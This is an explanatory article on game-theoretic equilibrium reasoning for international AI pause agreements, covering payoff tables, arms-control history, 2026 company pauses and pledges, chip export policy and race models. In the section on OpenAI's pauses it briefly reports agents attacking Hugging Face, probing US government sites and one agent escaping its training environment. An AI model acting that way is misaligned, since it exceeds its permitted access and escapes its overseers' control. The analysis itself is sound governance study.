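# Equilibrium reasoning in AI governance and the risk of defection from international AI agreements

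## What it means to check whether an agreement is an equilibrium

Equilibrium reasoning is a way to judge whether an agreement between rivals would last. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Arms control scholars have used it since the early nuclear age. In AI governance, people mostly apply it to proposals for a treaty or pause under which states and companies would stop building more powerful AI systems until someone can show how to control them.

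*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a draft of such a pause. It aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains, and proposes reaching the full agreement in stages. It lists the agreement's drawbacks: lost benefits from AI, some risk of authoritarian abuse, the end of the US technological lead, possible leaks of sensitive information through verification (the checks that parties make on one another), and losses for industry and financial markets. A government official could accept every item on this list and still not know whether the agreement would survive its first five years.

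Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), asks what measure would show the US and China that the pause had done its job, and what would happen if they disagreed about whether they had met it. He also asks whether Washington would need capital controls to stop American investors from funding chip plants and AI laboratories in third countries, and whether it would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers. The last two questions concern people who might do better by evading the agreement than by complying with it. Checking whether an agreement is an equilibrium means asking whether this is true of any party, including the governments that signed.

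Checking whether an agreement is an equilibrium requires five terms. An *actor* is anyone whose choice affects the result, such as a government or a company. A *payoff* is how good an outcome is for an actor, by that actor's own standards and with all the drawbacks counted. A *best response* is the choice that gives an actor its highest payoff, given what the others are doing. A choice is *dominant* if it is the best response whatever the others do. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs.

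Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, illustrate equilibrium with two friends choosing between two coffee shops. Each has a different favourite, but both would rather sit together than alone. If they are both at the same shop, neither gains by leaving for the other. Meeting at either shop is therefore an equilibrium, and neither friend has a dominant choice. In both equilibria, one friend gets the coffee they like less, so an equilibrium doesn't have to be fair or even good. Roussel and colleagues point out that the method identifies which outcomes are stable, but not which of them the players will reach.

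### Two states and a weapon

Suppose two states, A and B, can each build a new weapon. Building costs 1. A state that builds alone can take 2 from the other. If both build, neither can take anything, and each loses the 1 it spent. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

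If B refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and 1 by building (the 2 it takes minus the 1 it spends). If B builds, A gets −2 by refraining and −1 by building. Building is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so building is dominant for B too. Both therefore build and get −1, though both would have preferred the 0 they would have got if both had refrained. Neither state has made a mistake or misread the other, and the result would be the same even if each knew exactly what the other was thinking.

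British army planners reasoned this way in 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The political scientist Jervis (1978) reprints part of their memorandum in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. If Britain built alone, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia built alone, it would gain the advantage and Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a lot of money without improving its position. The memorandum favoured building the railway.

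That covers three of the four cells. The writer never considered the case in which neither country builds, an omission that Jervis thinks strongly biased the analysis. Anyone checking an agreement needs that case, because it is the outcome the agreement is meant to produce. If Britain preferred being the only one with a railway to mutual restraint, the two empires were in the position of A and B. But the railway was expensive, and perhaps Britain would have preferred to save the money as long as Russia did too, in which case a promise of mutual restraint might have held. The memorandum doesn't compare these two outcomes, so we can't tell from it which one Britain preferred.

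### The two questions

Checking whether a proposed agreement is an equilibrium means asking whether the actors are already following their incentives and whether any of them would gain by leaving the agreement once it exists.

The first question is about the situation before anyone signs. In the weapon example, both states build because each does better by building. Speeches, petitions and joint declarations against arms races don't change the payoffs in the table, so both leaders could agree with them and keep building. When actors are in this situation, appeals alone won't change what they do, and a proposal has to change either their payoffs or what they expect the others to do.

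To answer the second question, we start in the top left cell, where both states keep the agreement, and check whether either would gain by changing its own choice. Both would, since A can go from 0 to 1 by building while B refrains, and B can do the same. Breaking or leaving an agreement for this kind of advantage, openly or in secret, is called *defection*. If the agreement is only a promise not to build the weapon, both states have a reason to defect.

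The promise need not stay bare, though. The table assumes that each state chooses once, without seeing what the other has done. Suppose instead that building takes a while and that B can watch A's construction sites. If B notices in time and starts its own programme, A ends up with −1 where it had hoped for 1. B has good reason to respond, since −1 is better than the −2 it would suffer by sitting still. Write *p* for the chance that B notices and responds in time. A's expected payoff from cheating is then

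(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*,

which is below zero whenever *p* is more than one half. So two states with exactly the same appetites as before will now keep the agreement, provided each thinks the other more likely than not to catch it in time and do something about it. The one-half comes from the invented payoffs and would shift with them. A bigger prize for the lone builder would require a higher *p*. At a prize of 20 instead of 2, cheating brings 19 if it works and still costs 1 if it doesn't, and *p* has to exceed 95 percent.

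A proposal can also fail by banning something neither state would do anyway, and this failure is easier to miss because both states comply. Suppose the cost of building in the original table rises from 1 to 3. A lone builder now takes 2 and spends 3, for a payoff of −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets by refraining. If the other side builds, refraining yields −2 and building yields −3. Refraining is therefore dominant, and a treaty banning the weapon would have perfect compliance but change nothing. Sceptics suspect that many well-kept arms treaties are of this kind.

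So a proposal can fail because nobody would keep it, or it can be kept because it asks for nothing new. The agreements worth having are those that the parties would keep and that would change what they do. An agreement can do this in two ways. It can bring inspections and a prepared response, which change the payoff from cheating, as in the calculation with *p*. Or, as in the coffee shop example, it can move both actors to a better equilibrium when they are stuck in a worse one simply because each expects the other to stay there. Whether AI rivals are in this second type of situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, or in a *prisoner's dilemma* like the original weapon table is disputed.

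### Agreements without a court

Most people who sign contracts within a country never run this test, because the law has already changed the payoffs. A builder who takes the deposit and disappears, for example, can expect a lawsuit. States have no comparable protection. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no force of its own to carry out a ruling. Jervis argues that without an authority to make and enforce international law, cooperation that would reward everyone if all took part can be disastrous for a state whose partners drop out. Leaders also can't bind their successors, and a government that signs in good faith may be voted out two years later.

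States can make a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that each party prefers to keep, given what the others will do, with no higher authority to compel it. Such an agreement doesn't require goodwill, though for a long time people assumed that arms agreements required something like it. Jervis recounts in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that in the late 1950s, most people concerned with disarmament thought either that it had to wait until the superpowers were on better terms or that it would itself improve relations. Anyone who said that the United States and the Soviet Union had military interests in common risked sounding soft on Communism.

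In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies based on shared interests. Their definition became the most widely used one, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They wrote that a country's military relation with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". The two sides share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, in holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and in limiting the violence if war comes. They can cooperate on these while remaining enemies in every other respect. The states in the weapon table also have a shared interest, because their payoffs add up to 0 if both refrain and to −2 if both build.

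An agreement can be an equilibrium without reducing the number of weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, a paper from the same period, warns that the level of armament may not fall at all by some measures. In the same debates, Henry Kissinger used "equilibrium" to mean a balance of strength between retaliatory forces, which can exist even when both states have strong reasons to cheat.

Jervis also gives some reason to be modest about what clever treaty design can achieve. He attributes the arms control breakthroughs of the Gorbachev years less to technology or intellectual ingenuity than to changes inside the Soviet Union. In equilibrium terms, the payoffs changed for reasons that no treaty drafter controlled, and they can change back in the same way.

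### The AI race at the end of 2026

To put AI into a table like this, we need to know who the players are. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier in the United States as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of developers with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and the food-delivery company Meituan.

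Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. Those leads are short by the standards of weapons programmes. If the United States stopped development alone, it could expect Chinese developers to catch up within a year.

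Much of the argument about agreements concerns *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. A treaty could limit compute because training a leading model takes a great deal of it, and large stocks of chips are easier to find and count than ideas. The United States already restricts the sale of high-end chips to China, and the German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese firms have responded by building open models on technology that is merely good enough. The restriction doesn't fully hold back development. Gul notes that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model without any Nvidia hardware.

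A pause would stop developers from building AI systems beyond some limit. Drafters might freeze capabilities at their current level, forbid training runs above a certain amount of compute, cap the number of chips any one organisation may hold, or ban particular dangerous abilities. None of these requires switching off the models people already use. A pause is also stronger than the "pacing" that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in the autumn. Pacing, as Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lets training continue while companies take longer over safety and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

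Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Equilibrium reasoning can help assess only the feasibility claim, because it predicts what actors would do given their preferences, not whether the world would be better off with a pause. The forecaster Eli Lifland disagrees with both claims. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and that an international deal is therefore probably necessary.

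Many objections to a pause concern only one cell of the table, the one in which A refrains, B builds, and A does badly. After a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing it, and warned that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That may well be right, but it doesn't establish whether China would build if the United States had verifiably stopped, or whether either country would want to leave a pause that both were keeping.

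The more ambitious objection applies to the whole table. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* holds that pausing is a dominated strategy, meaning that some other choice always does better, however dangerous a state believes superintelligence to be. Roussel and colleagues conclude instead that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest if the states fear a loss of control enough. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, gives some support to both views. It begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that adding shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

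The original example assumes that the weapon would not harm the state that built it. If a state that builds superintelligence alone has a fair chance of losing control of it, the table's payoff of 1 for building alone is too high, and the true payoff may be lower than the 0 for not building.

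## Whether AI companies and governments are already following their incentives

In the weapon example, we knew the payoffs and worked out the behavior from them. Nobody can look up the payoffs of OpenAI or the US government, so people usually infer these actors' incentives from their behavior.

To judge whether a company or government is already following its incentives, an observer compares its conduct with the alternatives open to it. If no alternative would leave the actor better off by its own standards, its conduct is a best response. If one would, either something is preventing it from switching or the observer has misjudged its payoffs.

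People tend to infer a company's interests from its conduct, as in "Anthropic keeps training larger models, so this must be in its interest." This is circular, because if Anthropic had stopped, the same reasoning would have led to the conclusion that stopping was in its interest. We need separate evidence that the conduct benefits the company, such as what happened to a company that acted differently, or whether conduct changed when its downsides did.

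The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequate Equilibria*, asks when we should expect an institution to have already done the sensible thing. If a large company's shares were obviously too cheap, traders would buy them until they weren't, so an amateur should assume the easy profit is gone. Yudkowsky contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was far too tight. Nobody could get rich by correcting the policy, and the officials who set it earned no bonus when the economy grew. The policy's survival was therefore weak evidence that it was right.

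Yudkowsky traces such failures to three causes. The people who decide may not be the ones who benefit, they may lack information they can trust, or everyone may be stuck in an equilibrium that nobody can leave on their own, as when scientists submit to a prestigious journal because other good scientists do. With AI, it is also possible that nothing has failed and restraint is against the actor's interest.

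Suppose a company could delay its next model by six months. It loses 10 by delaying if its rivals carry on, and 2 if they delay too. Delaying also lowers the chance of catastrophe, a reduction worth *b* to the company. Why the company doesn't delay depends on the value of *b* and who perceives it.

| Why the company doesn't delay | In the example | What could change its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Delay is against its interest | *b* is 1, less than the cost even if everyone delays | Fines, liability or rewards that alter the payoffs |
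| It is waiting for its rivals | *b* is 5, enough for a joint delay but not a lone one | A common rule, with checks |
| Its leaders hold different beliefs about the risk | *b* is 15, but they think it is 1 | Evidence about the risk |
| The decision-maker's interest differs from the company's | *b* is 15 for the company, but a delay would cost the chief executive their job | Changes to pay, ownership or who decides |

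A treaty with excellent inspections would help companies that are willing to delay but are waiting for their rivals to do the same. It would not influence a company whose leaders think the danger is imaginary, because they would see no reason to sign. The example also overstates how much safety a company gains by delaying alone. If a rival's model can cause the same catastrophe, delaying alone reduces the risk less than delaying together, which gives each company more reason to wait for the others.

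These explanations predict different conduct. A company that is waiting for its rivals should offer to restrain itself if they do the same and welcome a rule that binds everyone, whereas a company with no interest in restraint should oppose that rule. If beliefs are the obstacle, conduct should change after new evidence, even if rivals haven't changed theirs. If the obstacle is a decision-maker's private interest, a change of leadership or pay should have more effect than new evidence or rivals' restraint.

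### How strong are the incentives?

AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people often assume, without showing it, that incentives make restraint impossible. Grace lists valuable technologies that societies have held back, including human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. For example, US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A strep from the 1970s until the 2000s. The infection kills about half a million people a year, so someone reasoning only from demand would have predicted a vaccine.

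Grace also suspects that people who think about AI risk treat any pressure, however small, as if it were unlimited. A company may gain from releasing a model in March instead of June and still survive a June release. We can't tell how long a delay it could survive just from knowing that it has an incentive to hurry.

Her examples are weaker evidence about rivalry between states, because no government saw another's strep vaccine as a military threat, and drug companies that broke the rules faced a regulator. But the examples do put the burden of proof on anyone who says that competition leaves AI companies no choice. In 2026 the companies supplied some evidence on whether it does.

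### The pauses and pledges of 2026

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatories. They describe each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI research. On this account, companies are carrying on while they wait for others to slow down with them. The signatories are in a position to know, but this explanation also excuses their employers.

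OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in three months, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The first pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI startup Hugging Face, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety. The second pause came in September, after another agent got out of its training environment. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to pause again.

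Neither pause depended on a rival doing the same. OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is plausible but is the company's own description. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one, which is a real loss. But the report also says that the pause covered only internal development, so ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers kept running.

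OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites, and lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. A company in that position might pause to avoid a scandal even if its leaders gave no thought to human extinction. Still, the pauses count against the claim that competition prevents any company from holding back alone, since OpenAI remained a leading company even though its rivals didn't pause.

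The pauses are weaker evidence that the field slowed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly its base models predict a fixed body of unseen text. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The acceleration began in February, before any of the pauses, so it doesn't show what they achieved. But it does show that a company can pause twice in a year and still have its fastest year of progress.

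Anthropic's conduct is harder to classify. In September, Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic to only one of them on its own, giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The other two would limit the rate of progress, first through coordination among companies, with government help where competition law gets in the way, and then through coordination among governments. Letting in evaluators puts trade secrets at some risk, but it doesn't require a company to delay training. Anthropic thus took the least demanding step alone and made the more demanding ones conditional on coordination. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what we'd expect a company to say if it was waiting for its rivals.

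*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) gives a less flattering explanation. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader can benefit from rules that hold everyone to a similar pace, because they make it harder to overtake. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, also responded favourably to the call. This is only weak evidence against the theory that only the leader wanted a slowdown, since they could respond favourably without committing to slow down.

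### What Anthropic would do alone

In November, Anthropic made its pledge specific. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

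The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, modelled the delay's effect on safety. Lifland reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

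The estimate doesn't measure how much the pledge cost Anthropic. A company can lose six weeks of sales from its next model even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) provides better evidence of the cost. It reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects, which was probably expensive because good researchers are scarce.

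Investors don't seem to have minded the announcement. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence, particularly for a stock that had dipped below its offer price the week before, but it doesn't support the idea that the market punishes any company that slows down.

In the November essay, Amodei gives recruitment as a reason restraint can benefit a company. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. If he's right, some safety measures help companies recruit, and rivals that copy them are following their incentives too. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part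 of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, only partly agrees, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has no choice.

The best evidence that Anthropic is waiting for others is a different pledge in the same essay. Amodei proposes a law under which a company that trains a significantly more capable model must wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will observe such a wait on its own, as an experiment, for 14 days, about a fifth of what it would accept if the law bound everyone.

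That is what the waiting explanation predicts. If restraint were simply against Anthropic's interest, we'd expect the company to oppose the law. Fourteen days may instead be a cautious trial that Anthropic means to lengthen, or the company may want a law that would hurt its rivals more, but the waiting explanation accounts for the gap without either assumption.

The difference between a 14-day and a 60-day wait also matters for safety. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Lifland's own estimates are of similar size, with the shorter wait delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the longer one by about two months. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model,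 which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer almost too inadequate for words.

These estimates assume that the wait applies to each new model. If so, the 14-day wait would involve much more restraint than the six-week delay, even though it is shorter.

### The proposal for shared limits

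On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes competition as good for progress and choice, but also as a reason for governments to want the most capable systems. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports the company's argument that shared rules are necessary so that cautious laboratories aren't left behind.

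The proposal is designed to depend on what rivals do. So far it also commits OpenAI to almost nothing because, as Constantin notes, OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A company might start with a vague proposal because it wants real limits and hopes to get others to negotiate, or because it wants to look responsible without giving anything up. We can't tell which is true here until someone suggests a specific number for the limit.

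OpenAI did accept a disadvantage by publishing the measurement behind the proposal. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss and published the company's own record. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and regards it as a real sacrifice.

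On 4 December, Anthropic responded by disclosing the same information its rival had disclosed less than two weeks earlier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. The exchange was small, but no contract required either company to disclose information its rival could use.

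Kaplan also objected to using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Companies could game the measure. A limit on loss would also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which it would leave unrestricted. That last objection is equilibrium reasoning, and it is sound even though Anthropic might also prefer a measure that suits its own strengths.

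### What the companies' policies say about acting alone

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. According to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization*, a new set of principles replaced the charter in April 2026.

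OpenAI's new principles, like two of its other statements, instead treat restraint as something for companies to do together. *Our principles* anticipates periods in which the company will need to work with governments and other AI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". The earlier *AI progress and recommendations* asks whether "the whole field" should slow down. In its response to the July staff letter, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company expected that the world might need to pace AI at some point.

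Some policies have let a company relax its own safeguards if a rival fails to take comparable precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly disclose the adjustment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception. The reasoning is that holding back achieves little if someone else has already created the danger.

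A company might adopt clauses like these because it is waiting for others or because it wants an excuse. Such clauses are also poor predictors of conduct. OpenAI stopped training in September while its competitors continued, although nothing in the April 2026 principles obliged it to.

### The US government and chips

A government can change the payoffs of every company under its jurisdiction, so it has less reason than a company to wait for domestic rivals. The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, with little setup time. If so, inability doesn't explain much of the government's inaction either, and one of the other explanations must apply.

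Donald Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 point to more than one reason for rejecting a pause. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). This suggests that he doesn't believe the danger is real, and a president with that belief has no reason to support a pause, however well its inspections work. Later that month, Condon reports, Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot.

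By early November, Trump didn't mind guardrails provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026). That sounds more like waiting. Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026). No single remark should be taken as the true American position, because he could make or drop most of them without consequence.

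Chip policy is a better test, because the restrictions on sales to China cost American companies substantial revenue. In 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, urged the government to block Chinese companies' orders for about 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, worth more than $16 billion. It also said earlier controls had worked poorly. News of planned limits on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, had leaked almost six months early, and Huawei had used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

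IFP attributes some of this to chip companies' incentives. Software on a chip can reveal which country the chip is in, but the leading American firms had done little to adopt it. According to IFP, they profit indirectly from smuggling, and the government had given no clear signal that it would reward them for stopping it. IFP proposes changing these incentives by placing lighter export restrictions on chips that can report their location.

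The think tank also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so it could make chips for other buyers instead of for China. If so, losing the Chinese orders should have cost Nvidia little. Yet Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion when the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, campaigned against the controls. When an actor fights hard for something that should hardly matter to it, the observer has probably misjudged its payoffs. Nvidia had stock designed for China that it couldn't easily sell elsewhere, and Huang warned that controls would hand the market to Huawei.

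But in July 2025 the government told Nvidia that H20 sales could resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent.

A government that believed the first country to build superintelligence would dominate all others would probably not sell its rival the chips to build it in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Perhaps the administration didn't believe this. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* argues that American talk of an AI race is mostly about general technological competition, not a struggle for survival. Or perhaps officials saw the danger but responded to Nvidia's lobbying, in which case their interests differed from the country's. Huang argued that China would become more independent if it had to build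 its own chips. If officials accepted that, selling was a best response given their beliefs.

Some lobbying is for tighter chip controls. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three such bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei presents export controls as a way to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. They would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, just as looser controls would help Nvidia's sales. Neither company has had to argue against its own interest, so we can learn little from their lobbying about what either would sacrifice for safety.

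### When beliefs change

An actor's conduct shows, at best, the incentives it perceives, and those perceptions can change faster than the rest of the payoff table. Amodei writes that proposals to slow AI in 2023 made little sense to him because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. By September 2026, he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Competition between the companies had not eased. An observer who had inferred from Anthropic's conduct in 2023 that it would never delay a model would have been wrong three years later.

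He has also said that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As long as the company believes that someone could, no one can tell from its conduct whether it would keep that promise.

An agreement could lose support in the same way. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that frightened people, and two quiet years might persuade a company or a president that the danger had passed. A company that fears catastrophe has a reason to comply even when nobody is watching, while one that fears embarrassment has a reason only if it expects to be found out. When either motive would lead a company to pause, outsiders can't tell from the pause which one it has.

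## Which game the AI race is

Two states that both want to win a race are hard to tell apart from two states that would both gladly stop if the other did, because both pairs build as fast as they can. The two pairs need different things from an agreement, so its drafters need to know which pair they are dealing with.

In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the one in the original weapon table, a state does better by building even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Inspectors who report that the rival is holding back therefore only confirm that the state can gain by cheating. The agreement has to punish cheating with a penalty that outweighs the gain.

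In a stag hunt, a state that is sure its rival will cooperate has no reason to defect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 for defecting alone, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. A player who expects the other to cooperate does better by cooperating (3 rather than 2), and a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting (1 rather than 0), so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. An agreement in this game has to assure each state that the other will comply. An inspection report showing that one state is complying gives the other a reason to comply too.

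The prisoner's dilemma is still the usual description of the AI race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI systems, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control equilibrium around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because the incentive to race ahead would be too great.

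### Racing by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of the AI race, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, with no option to stop. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

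A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. When no team knows how able anyone is, including itself, each chooses a level of care equal to

μ / (*e* × *n*),

up to a maximum of 1. Here μ is the highest ability a team could have, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

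Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know about ability. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 percent if each team learns its own ability, and it is just as high if everyone's ability is public. When abilities are public, the leader cuts corners if it can see a rival close behind. Monitoring under an agreement could therefore add to the danger if it reveals ability, but an inspector can confirm that a data centre is idle without learning how good its owner's methods are. By this reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic took some risk when they published their loss curves, since each learned how close the other was.

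Teams in this model can build AI slowly and carefully, but they can't choose not to build it. When enmity between teams is high, a team has little to lose by gambling on safety, because a disaster is hardly worse for it than losing the race. So we can use the model to explain why racing teams neglect safety, but not to predict whether they would keep to a pause.

### Where one game becomes the other

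*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds the risk of catastrophe to the same weapon table. Winning the race with a controlled AI has a payoff of *W*, losing to a rival's controlled AI has a payoff of −*L*, and a catastrophe has a payoff of −*D*. The winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. If neither side builds the AI, both get 0.

Suppose A is certain that B will pause. If A pauses too, it gets 0. If A builds, its expected payoff is

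(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*.

A prefers to pause when this is below zero, which happens when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

The race is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In Ash's view, a state can't retaliate once its rival has switched on a working superintelligence. But 50 percent is the right threshold only for someone who thinks extinction is no worse than victory is good. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, which is what worries Ash, because a state that is sure its rival has stopped isn't going to lose.

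Suppose A is certain that B will build. The post assumes that *L* equals *W* and that two racers are equally likely to win, so the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing cancel out, and A's payoff from racing is −*pD*. If A pauses, it gets −(1 − *p*)*L* − *pD*, which is worse for any *p* below 1. Racing is therefore the best response to racing on both sides of the threshold, so we can't tell from a race in progress which game the racers are in.

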